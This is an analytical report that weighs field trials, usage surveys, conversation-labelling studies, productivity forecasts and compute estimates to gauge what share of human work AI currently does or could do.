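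The 12% gain is the better measure of work. With the same amount of labor, it is equivalent to freeing about 11% of hours. Both groups had AI, so the gain came from knowing where to use it. This is direct evidence that firms use AI below its capacity even when they have the tools and the training.

### Mammograms with one reader

The largest randomized trial of AI in ordinary work, MASAI, tested image-recognition software in Sweden's breast screening program, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10, with the software's assessment of the images to help them.

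Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *The Lancet*. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers were found between screenings and were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI in the interim results. The trial's rules explain nearly all of that. If a tenth of exams score 10 and get two readings while the rest get one, radiologists do 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, a cut of 45%. The important finding is that they caught more cancers even without all those second readings.

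Even a perfect program couldn't have cut the workload by more than half, because one radiologist still had to read every exam. And reading screening mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job.

### How much work the trials show

| Trial | AI and date | Measured change | Hours freed for the same output | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Chat assistant, 2020–21 | 15% more problems solved per hour | 13% | – |
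| Cui and colleagues | Code completion, 2022–23 | 26% more pull requests among users | 21% | 6% to 32% |
| Wang and colleagues | Customer service agent, 2024 | Chats 3% shorter | About 3% | – |
| METR, first trial | Code editor with AI, early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | −19% | −39% to −2% |
| METR, second trial, returning developers | AI tools of late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time | 18% | −9% to 38% |
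| METR, second trial, new developers | AI tools of late 2025 | Tasks took 4% less time | 4% | −9% to 15% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Coding agents, 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | 19% | 13% to 25% |
| MASAI, interim results | Image recognition | 44% fewer readings | 44% of reading time | – |

Most of these figures are well below the share of work that AI could do according to exposure ratings. One reason is that nearly all the trials measure what a person and AI do together. Such a trial understates AI's capacity if AI could do the task alone. The Swedish trial, for example, would understate it if the program could safely read low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

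The results also go out of date quickly. The support study appeared in a journal in 2025, more than four years after its workers got an assistant based on GPT-3. The time horizons METR measures grew from minutes to hours in less than two years. Medical software has changed less. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of the Swedish trial's program gives the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detects, up from 87.1%, but does no better on those that appear between screenings.

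Control groups also change over time. In 2020 they had no generative AI, but the engineers Microsoft compared in 2026 could all use older AI tools. Such a trial measures how much better the new AI is than the old, which is less than the total work AI can do.

Workers may also keep the time they save for themselves. If a programmer finishes her usual work by Thursday evening and takes it easy on Friday, researchers who count pull requests will find no gain, even though AI has freed a fifth of her week. This problem matters less at Alibaba, which pays its support workers per chat. METR avoids it by timing each task.

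The choice of tasks, however, pushes the figures up. Employers try AI where they expect it to help, and customer chats and code suit it unusually well because they are text and companies have millions of past examples. Applying a 13% or 20% saving to all work would therefore overstate what the same AI could do.

More output doesn't always mean more work gets done. At Accenture, the share of software builds that succeeded fell by 17% among Copilot users, though there was no clear change at Microsoft. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length, but took longer to finish them.

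Automating one task can also cause delays at the next. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters in the interview trial needed about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one. Suppose a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes interviewing each applicant and 5 minutes reviewing the interview. If AI does the interview and her review takes 10 minutes, she saves 60% of her time, instead of the 80% she would save if reviewing still took 5. If reviewing was already the bottleneck in hiring, the firm now fills its jobs more slowly, even though each hire takes less of its recruiters' time.

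Something like this may be happening in software. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI programming, reports that by 2024 most developers expected AI to make them more productive, while their organizations were delivering software more slowly and less reliably. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings.

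These delays reduce what firms get from AI now, but they reduce its capacity only if firms can't fix them. Within the year that Davidson's definition allows, the recruitment firm could shorten its interview reports or move recruiters from interviewing to reviewing. A trial that leaves the rest of the firm unchanged can't measure how much time those changes would save.

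## Usage data

Usage data doesn't depend on prices, so a free translation counts the same as a paid one. It also covers far more workplaces than any trial could. Researchers can survey people about their use, sort the conversations that AI companies store, or count the text that models process. These methods measure how much people use AI, not how much work it could do, and a request to a chatbot doesn't always result in finished work.

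### From users to hours saved

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, and 45% of workers used it for their jobs. The figures come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 people. In November 2025, the survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The same article cites a survey by Jon Hartley and others that found 36% at about that time.

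The measured share of workers who use AI depends a lot on the survey question. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* describes a Gallup poll from February 2026 in which 50% of employees used AI at work at all, but only 28% used it daily or weekly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that 30% of people who use AI at work hadn't used it in the past week.

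These percentages measure how many people use AI, not how much work it does, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Bick and colleagues therefore also ask people how long they spend using AI, and how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without it. Suppose ten people work 40 hours each, four of them use AI, and each of the four would have needed 2 more hours without it. AI has then saved 8 hours out of the 400 worked, or 2%.

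The real figures are close to that.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | Nearly 40% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Working hours that involved AI | 5.7% | Mid-2025 |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | Second quarter of 2026 |

The second row comes from Poleg, a commentator who charts the survey, and the third from The Economist. The last row comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site, which starts at 1.4% in late 2024. According to FRED, the time saving in business and financial occupations was 3.2% in the first quarter of 2026, about twice the figure a year earlier.

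In mid-2025, people used AI during 5.7% of their work hours and reported saving time equal to about 1.8% of work hours. Without AI, that work would have taken 7.5% of hours, so AI cut the time for it by roughly a quarter, in line with the better results from field experiments. The total saving is small mainly because people used AI for so little of their week.

Self-reported savings could be badly wrong. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down. The questionnaire could also understate large savings, because its highest answer is "more than 4" hours. An engineer whose agents did 20 hours of work gives the same answer as one who saved 5. In the Census Bureau's survey, 15% of the past week's users said AI had saved them three to four hours, and another 15% said it had saved them more. If 15% of users answering the questionnaire chose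 its top answer, and each had saved 20 hours instead of 5, the national total would be about 4.4% instead of 2.2%. Most of them surely saved less than 20 hours, but a few very heavy users could still raise the total.

The number of hours people spend using AI is also becoming a worse measure of how much work it does, because someone can spend five minutes giving an agent instructions and get back an afternoon's work. Average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work have been flat since late 2024, but this doesn't show that AI's contribution has been flat.

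Managers report even smaller gains than workers do. The Economist cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and others in which executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. This is compatible with what workers report, since few managers would notice a 2% saving, especially if employees kept some of it for themselves.

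### The same task with and without AI

Since August 2025, Bick and colleagues have shown each worker the ten most important tasks that O*NET lists for their occupation. Workers tick the tasks they do, then the ones they regularly use AI for. The highest rate is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients.

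For about 40% of tasks, between 20% and 50% of the people who do the task use AI for it. The task alone explains about 11% of the variation in who uses AI for what. Adding the individual worker raises that to 44%, because some people use AI for much of their work while others with similar work hardly use it. Age, sex, race and education account for very little of the increase.

This is good evidence that use is well below capacity. If AI helps one market analyst prepare a report, it could probably help the analyst at the next desk. Experience seems to matter, since people who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of an average of 4.7 tasks in their jobs. (Keen people may simply have started sooner.)

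Workers who give the same survey answer may still do different things, and some have good reasons to avoid AI. Only 8% of receptionists use it, although their exposure rating predicts 54%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, fixed procedures and weak incentives limit clerical workers' use of AI. A firm could remove some of those obstacles within a year, but probably not all.

If every worker saved the same share of their hours as people who used AI in the past week, the country would save about 5.4% of all work hours. That is too high an estimate of what would be saved if everyone used AI as current users do, because current users tend to have the work it suits best. But it could easily be too low an estimate of how much work AI could save, because even current users apply it to only some of the tasks it could help with.

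### Sorting conversations without reading them

AI companies have records of what people asked, but staff can't read millions of private conversations, so an AI model usually sorts them. It matches each conversation to a task from a list and passes on only the label. Researchers then publish the totals.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024. After removing personal details, they had GPT-4o match each conversation to O*NET's 332 general work activities. To check the model's answers, three people labeled a sample without seeing them.

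*Working with AI* labeled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is doing the work of a trainer. The two sets of labels had nothing in common in 40% of conversations. The second set is more useful for measuring whose work AI is doing.

Tomlinson and colleagues turn the labels into a score for each occupation:

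$$a = \sum_j w_j \, c_j \, s_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of activity *j* in the job, $c_j$ is the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task, and $s_j$ is the share in which the AI showed it could do at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity scores zero if it makes up less than 0.05% of use. The final score is the average of the scores from the two sets of labels.

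Suppose a job has three equally important activities. AI completes 80% of requests for the first and shows enough range in half of them, which gives 0.4. For the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 0.27. The third hardly appears in the records, so it counts as zero. The job's score is the average, 0.22, which doesn't mean that AI can do 22% of the job. Tomlinson and colleagues use the scores only to compare occupations, because the share of workers who seem affected changes greatly with the cutoff for counting an activity.

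A smaller model judged whether the AI had completed each task. Across activities, its verdicts correlated with users' thumbs-up ratings at more than 0.75. This is some evidence that the verdicts are accurate, but users rate the advice before they have tried it.

### What the labels get wrong

A classifier works from the text of a conversation and usually has to infer the user's job. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analyzing data. In O*NET's terms, the professor is researching a topic in their field, but a classifier could easily label the task "analyze data to identify trends," which isn't on O*NET's task list for economics professors.

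Labeling each message separately can overstate how common some tasks are. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji and others, labeled messages this way, using the ten messages before each one as context. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 15% of messages were labeled as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists for occupations with only 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do it as part of another task, such as writing a legal brief. In the survey, the ten most common AI-assisted tasks account for 22% of use, compared with 46–61% in the records from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

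The companies' records also differ from one another. The correlation between their task shares is 0.38 for OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.26 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and 0.08 for Anthropic and Microsoft. The products attract different people, but the studies also label use differently. For example, Microsoft's study can put one conversation under several activities, while Anthropic's assigns each conversation to a single task.

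Even perfect labels wouldn't turn a share of conversations into a share of work. Bick and colleagues write the number of conversations about a task as

$$C_t = \omega_t \, a_t \, n_t$$

where $\omega_t$ reflects how common the task is in the economy, $a_t$ is the share of people doing it who use AI, and $n_t$ is the number of conversations it takes to do the task once. If fixing a bug takes six conversations and translating a letter takes one, six times as many records will be about bugs even when AI helps with the same number of each.

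### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic (2026) studied a week of Claude use in February. On its consumer site, 42% of conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, which leaves about 46% for work. In Google's records for April, only 13.5% of conversations fell under paid work, so one company's mix is a poor guide to another's. The personal share also varies by day, rising from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends in Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026).

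Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five patterns and counts two of them as automation. In one, the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document"), and in the other, the user sends the result back with corrections until it is right. The other three count as augmentation, where the user develops work with Claude, has Claude check something, or learns from it. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations on the consumer site in February, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

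Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more work to it. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude were automated in 2025, though Anthropic's February data show a sharp drop in that share.

These labels describe how a person worked with Claude, not how much of the work Claude did. If someone delegates the drafting of a contract to Claude and then throws the draft away, the conversation still counts as automation. The product also affects the label. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude in a chat, but one prompt in Claude Code. The posts are similar, so the extra rounds don't by themselves show that Claude did much less of the writing in the chat.

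Usage data is more useful when it shows whether the work succeeded, which Anthropic began to estimate with data from November 2025. *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) reports that Claude completed 66% of tasks that require a college education, and that its success rate falls as tasks get longer, as it does in METR's tests. Claude also judges whether each task succeeded, but it sees only the conversation and not what happened afterward. It would therefore count a conversation as a success if the user got a confident wrong answer and left satisfied.

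People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks. Practice may explain the gap, but people who got poor results early on may also have stopped using Claude, which would leave them out of the later records.

### Observed exposure

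Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* combines the company's usage records with the 2023 exposure ratings in a measure called observed exposure. A task counts if the raters thought a language model could speed it up and the records show enough use of Claude for it at work. It gets full weight if the use is fully automated and half weight if a person and Claude do the task together. Each job's observed exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each task takes.

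Suppose a bookkeeper spends 30% of her time on data entry, which people mostly automate with Claude, 20% on summaries, which people write with Claude's help, and the rest on tasks that rarely appear in the usage records. Observed exposure counts the automated share in full, the assisted share at half, and the rest at zero, so her job's exposure is 0.3 + 0.2 × ½, or 40%.

In computer and mathematical occupations the figure is 33%, although the raters thought AI could speed up 94% of the work. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, work in occupations that score zero.

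The measure shows how widely AI use has spread across a job's tasks, so the 75% doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of programmers' work. A task counts in full once Claude's use for it passes a threshold, even if most people who do the task do it without Claude. The bookkeeper's job would score 40% even if she had never used Claude. Bick and colleagues' survey shows that AI use can be spread widely and still be very light.

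To measure capacity, it makes more sense to count a task once somebody has done it successfully with AI, since other people could do the same. But the half weight for augmentation is a convention and doesn't measure how much work AI does. The threshold also doesn't account for whether the output was good, and observed exposure leaves out everything people do only with other companies' products.

Anthropic's June report compares observed exposure with survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated what share of their tasks AI could do on its own. Their estimates were generally higher than observed exposure but lower than the 2023 ratings. Over a third expected that AI would be able to do at least most of their work a year later. The respondents are not typical workers, since they use Claude regularly and about 30% of them have computing jobs.

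### Time saved per conversation

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, for each of 100,000 conversations, how long the work would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes and cost $55 in wages without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

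Anthropic checked the first estimate in two ways. It first reworded the question for 1,800 conversations, and the answers hardly changed (correlations of 0.89 to 0.93), which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is accurate. The second, harder check used 1,000 software jobs for which developers had recorded their actual working time. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, which is quite good given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each job. It tended to overestimate short jobs and underestimate long ones.

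Nothing comparable tests the time people spend with AI, which is where the 80% is weakest. Claude can't see a user checking figures or rewriting the draft after the conversation ends. It also compares the conversation with a finished professional job, whether or not the user got one. If we take the 66% success rate as typical and assume that people redo failed tasks by hand, the saving falls from 80% to 46%, and time spent checking the results reduces it further:

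| What the estimate includes | Average time per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 18 minutes | 80% |
| Redoing the 34% that fail | 49 minutes | 46% |
| Also 15 minutes of checking each result | 64 minutes | 29% |

The last row is close to what field experiments have found. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and better models should fail less often, but the table shows why an 80% saving in the records and a 20% saving in a trial are consistent.

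Anthropic also extended its estimates to the whole economy. If everyone adopted the AI of late 2025 for the tasks in Anthropic's records over ten years, American labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. By the end of the decade, output per hour would be about 20% higher than otherwise.

We can convert that figure into a share of work. Anthropic's method treats tasks much as the CES formula does when σ is 1, so making a share *s* of the work five times as fast multiplies output by 5 to the power *s*. A 20% gain requires *s* to be about 0.11, so the estimate is equivalent to AI cutting the time by 80% on about 11% of American work, weighted by pay. If people produced the same mix of things as before, this would free about 9% of their hours. The output gain is larger because the method assumes people do more of whatever has become quicker.

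The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that counting failed tasks roughly halved the productivity forecast. The same correction would reduce the 9% of hours to around 5%. The 5% figure is closer to capacity than the survey's 2.2% because it assumes that everyone uses AI, but it covers only tasks that people were already bringing to Claude a year ago.

### Whose conversations they are

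*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing jobs account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer site and 52% of its business traffic, but only 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of the workforce but account for 0.7% of conversations. Collecting more conversations would not correct this imbalance, because they would come from the same kinds of people.

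The choice of usage records can change a study's conclusions. Yin and Ogut repeated one analysis of AI and employment ten times, changing only the usage records. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and it had opposite signs with Anthropic's business and consumer records. Weighting occupations by their share of the workforce shrank the effect by 93% with Anthropic's data and 42% with Microsoft's.

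Reweighting can't account for people who never use the product, or for work that has been fully automated. If a bank replaces its call center with a voice agent, the clerks who used to answer the phone don't appear in any chatbot's records. The early studies of ChatGPT and Claude also excluded employer-provided accounts, where a good deal of paid work happens. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published some data on business use.

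### Tokens and agent hours

A company can measure token use without guessing by adding up the fragments of text its models read and write. Exponential View estimated that token use grew 14-fold in a year, but the work AI did may not have grown as much, partly because agents use tokens when they retry tasks.

Models that reason at length before answering and agents that write to each other also use tokens on text that nobody asked for. If one agent writes a report, a second criticizes it, and the first rewrites it five times, the client still gets one report, but the agents may use ten times as many tokens as a single draft would.

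Token use rises with pay, but only loosely. Anthropic's June report found that conversations about the best-paid third of work used about twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist's question about two drugs may need only a short answer, even when a lot depends on it.

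Agents also make the count of conversations less reliable. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each as a separate task. When one agent starts another, the message it writes can look just like one from a person, according to METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). A check of 100 messages found no obvious mix-ups, but the sample was small and came only from METR's most advanced user.

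The time AI agents spend running can differ greatly from the amount of work they do. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the company's interactive agents were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. If an agent's hour counted the same as a person's, AI would be doing 86% of the company's work. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development that month, a much lower figure, though the two cover different parts of the company.

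### When use is a floor on capacity

If AI correctly translated a letter from a Portuguese bank, then AI can translate such letters, whatever the exposure ratings or prices. Use therefore sets a minimum for AI's capacity, but only when the work was good enough for somebody to rely on. The number of requests is weak evidence of how much work met that standard.

The best evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they did with AI output. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and largely reworked or redid 5%. A fifth of respondents said AI now does at least one task they used to pass to a coworker or contractor.

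Yet the same workers reported saving time on only 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all. So people keep a lot of AI output that didn't save them any time. Some of it may be better than what they would have written, or may have taken several attempts to get. In either case, it would be wrong to count the whole task as work that AI saved them.

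Output can be wrong even when the user keeps it. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. These employees have started building tools to monitor the agents instead, and presumably some of the output is used without anyone reading it.

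## Combining the measures into one estimate

Economists who forecast AI's effect on productivity multiply several partial measures together. Most use a formula that follows from a theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose data entry makes up 2% of all the costs in an economy and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce what it did before for 0.2% less. Adding up these savings over every task AI affects gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP):

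$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{share of tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

This estimate weights each task by its share of total costs. Forecasters usually split each term into two factors. The share of tasks affected is the share exposed to AI times the fraction of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate. The average cost saving is the saving on labor times labor's share of costs.

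The theorem is exact only for small changes. When a task gets much cheaper, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, so each further saving adds less to the overall gain. The error is small for changes of the size most forecasters consider. In one case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the formula gives a gain of 3.2% and the full model gives 2.9%.

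### Two forecasts ten times apart

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used the formula to forecast that AI would raise American TFP by 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it that same year and got 6.8%. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page last updated in November 2026, lists their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
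|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Of the three inputs, exposure affects the estimate most. Raising Acemoglu's exposure figure from 20% to 60% increases his result to 2.0%. Changing only the share that is profitable to automate increases it to 1.4%, and changing only the cost saving increases it to 1.0%. Aghion and Bunel reach 6.8% because they use higher values for all three inputs, which are multiplied together.

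Both forecasts predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. Later work has raised the exposure figure from Acemoglu's 20% to about 40%. Arnon got 40% by interpreting the categories in the same ratings differently, and Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga got 40.2% of working hours from new ratings. An exposure figure of 40% would double Acemoglu's gain to 1.3%, and it makes Aghion and Bunel's 60% look high.

The evidence on cost savings is more mixed. In trials where people work with AI, most savings are still below 27% of hours, although the engineers in Microsoft's study already had older AI tools. When an agent does a whole piece of work, the AI may cost only a few percent of what people would have charged, so the saving could be far above 40% if the result needs little checking. A single average hides this difference. I expect the average to rise as agents take over more work, but the trials haven't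 yet measured that.

### Where the 23% came from

Acemoglu's 23% comes from the computer vision study that Arnon also used. In it, Svanberg and others asked whether a vision system would cost a firm less than the wages it saved.

Whether automating a task saves money depends heavily on the size of the firm. Suppose a system that spots damaged parcels costs $60,000 a year, including cameras and upkeep. A shop with one clerk who earns $50,000 a year and spends a tenth of the day inspecting parcels would save only $5,000 a year in wages, so it shouldn't buy the system. A warehouse with 30 such clerks would save $150,000, which is more than the system costs.

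One general-purpose language model can write emails for both a shop and a warehouse. Its developer spreads the cost of training over millions of customers, so the shop pays only a few cents for a draft.

Checking has the opposite effect. A person may have to read every contract that AI drafts, whereas a company with a reliable camera system doesn't need someone to look at every parcel again. The 23% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all AI. It is probably too low for desk work with easily checked results, but it could be about right, or even too high, for work where checking takes nearly as long as doing the job.

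### An estimate of capacity

Hulten's formula gives a gain in productivity, which depends on how much of the work firms actually hand over. To estimate capacity instead, we can multiply

$$\text{capacity} = E \times q \times v$$

where *E* is the share of work, by pay, that raters think AI could do, *q* is the share of attempts that turn out well enough to use, and *v* is the part of that successful work that is still worth having after people have checked the output and the firm has paid for the AI. If checking a task takes longer than AI saves, *v* is zero for that task.

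In GDPval, OpenAI's test on professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat an expert 70.9% of the time, so *q* is 0.71. Reviewing a result took experts 27% as long as doing the work. For every 100 hours of expert work, AI therefore replaces 71 hours but adds 27 hours of checking. The net saving is 44 hours, so *v* is 44/71, or 0.62. Multiplying *q* and *v* by Arnon's 40% for *E* gives a capacity of about 18% of American work.

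Other defensible inputs give very different answers:

| Case | Rated doable (*E*) | Tested success (*q*) | Worth doing (*v*) | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.7%, for tools that exist | 50%, about the score for legal work in the MIT test | 0.23, from computer vision | 1.3% |
| Middle | 40%, Arnon | 71%, GPT-5.2 on GDPval | 0.62, after review time | 18% |
| High | 60%, Aghion and Bunel | 82%, usable work from GPT-5 | 0.9, assumed | 44% |

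The high case is 33 times the low one. The exposure rating contributes a factor of 5, the allowance for costs a factor of 4, and test scores, which get most of the attention, a factor of only 1.6.

I wouldn't treat the middle row as a best estimate. GDPval leaves out work that depends on colleagues or on a company's own software, so 71% is too high for the exposed work as a whole. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report from November 2026 in which six models tried tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. On the other hand, GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models would do better on the same test. Arnon's ratings also discount tasks that AI can only partly do, so multiplying by a success rate may discount some of them twice.

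Multiplying averages also causes an error. Suppose AI gets half of the exposed work right 95% of the time and the results are trivial to check (*v* = 1), but it gets the other half right 45% of the time and the results aren't worth checking (*v* = 0). The average success rate is 70% and the average *v* is 0.5, so multiplying them gives 35%. The true figure is 47.5%, because AI succeeds most on the work that is easiest to check. Programming may well be like this, since tests can catch many mistakes automatically.

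The 18% is a share of all American work, but Davidson's scale covers only cognitive work. According to Korinek and colleagues, 62.4% of American workers are in management, professional, sales and office jobs. If all the work AI could do were in those jobs and no other job involved any thinking, 18% of all work would be about 28% of cognitive work. Davidson also counts the mental part of physical jobs, so with these inputs the figure on his scale is between 18% and 28%.

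### Present use

The matching formula for what AI does now is adoption × hours assisted × time saved. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, about 40% of workers were using AI in 2025. They used it for about 14% of their hours, and each hour with AI saved about 19 minutes, or 0.32 of an hour. So

$$0.40 \times 0.14 \times 0.32 \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8% of all working hours. The figure has since risen to 2.2%.

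If every worker saved as much time as current users do, the total saving would be about 5.4%. To reach the middle estimate of capacity, each person would have to save more than three times that much. Getting non-users to start using chatbots would therefore close only a small part of the gap. Closing most of it would require giving AI more of each job and having it finish work with less supervision.

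### The measures side by side

The results below have different denominators, so an average of them would have no meaning.

| Measure | What it covers | Share of what | Date | Result | Likely error as a guide to AI's share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Exponential View's total | AI companies worldwide | World pay | Mid-2026 | 0.35% at a price ratio of 1, 17.5% at 0.02 | Too low at 1, probably too high at 0.02 |
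| AI GDP, Korinek and McKelvey | AI computing in American data centers | American GDP | 2025 | 0.8% | Too low, because it values answers near the cost of computing |
| Consumer surplus, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | American AI users aged 18 to 64 | American pay | July 2026 | 1.2% | Unclear: includes leisure, omits most of employers' gains |
| Exposure, Arnon | American jobs | Labor income | 2025 | 40% | Too high, because nobody tested AI on the tasks |
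| Existing tools, Chopra and colleagues | American jobs | Pay | 2025 | 11.7% | Unclear: assumes skills transfer, omits tools not yet built |
| GDPval | 220 digital tasks in 44 occupations | Comparisons with an expert | December 2025 | 70.9% | Too high for whole jobs, too low for newer models |
| Mertens and colleagues | Short written cases that take people 90 minutes | Answers | Third quarter of 2025 | Just over 70% | Too high for whole jobs, too low for newer models |
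| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects | October 2025 | 2.5% | Too low for newer agents |
| Support trial, Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support workers at one company | Their hours | 2020–21 | 13% | Too high for other jobs, too low for newer AI |
| Coding agents, Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers who used them | Their hours | Early 2026 | 19% | Too high for other jobs, but omits gains from older AI |
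| Time saved, Bick and colleagues | American workers | Working hours | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | Too low for capacity, unclear for use |
| Observed exposure, Anthropic | American occupations | Task time | Late 2025 | 14% | Too high for work done, but omits other companies' products |
| Claude conversations, after failed tasks | Tasks in Claude's records, if everyone used AI for them | American working hours | Late 2025 | About 5% | Too low for untried tasks, too high before checking |
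| Business use, Census Bureau | American firms | Firms | Late 2025 | 18% | Too high, because one user makes a firm count |

METR's time horizons aren't in the table because they are lengths of tasks, not shares of anything.

Several rows also share source data. Arnon's estimate and observed exposure both use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and GDPval and the MIT test both start from O*NET's task lists. Agreement between measures that share data is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

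### Enough AI to do the work

Davidson's scale also requires enough running copies of an AI to replace the people who do the work. One way to estimate how many workers a company's chips could replace is to divide the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day by the number an AI needs to do a day of human work.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies this method to OpenAI around September 2025, when its main model was GPT-5. The company had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's usage provides a check on that range. It sent about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for business customers' software brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch's combined estimate was 19 trillion.

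The harder part is converting a person's workday into tokens. If people think at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to roughly 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could have supplied the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. I trust the METR method more because it starts from attempts at real tasks rather than a guess about how many tokens a thought equals. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

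All of these workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. Seven million of them can't replace a single surgeon.

Capacity has grown quickly since then. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates that the world's chips could run 4.6 times as much agent work as a year earlier, although their raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Agents keep a lot of text in view while they work, so their speed often depends on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say more generally in *The Epoch Brief* that a chip can improve at running models much more than its arithmetic speed suggests.

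If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate and its newer models need as many tokens per task, the estimate rises from 7 million workers to about 32 million. The United States has roughly 100 million knowledge workers, so doing a fifth of their work would take the equivalent of about 20 million workers. On these numbers, a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent AI from doing 20% of American knowledge work if companies used the chips for that, but it could easily prevent AI from doing 20% of knowledge work worldwide. The interval is also so wide that OpenAI might have had too few chips for even a small part of the American work.

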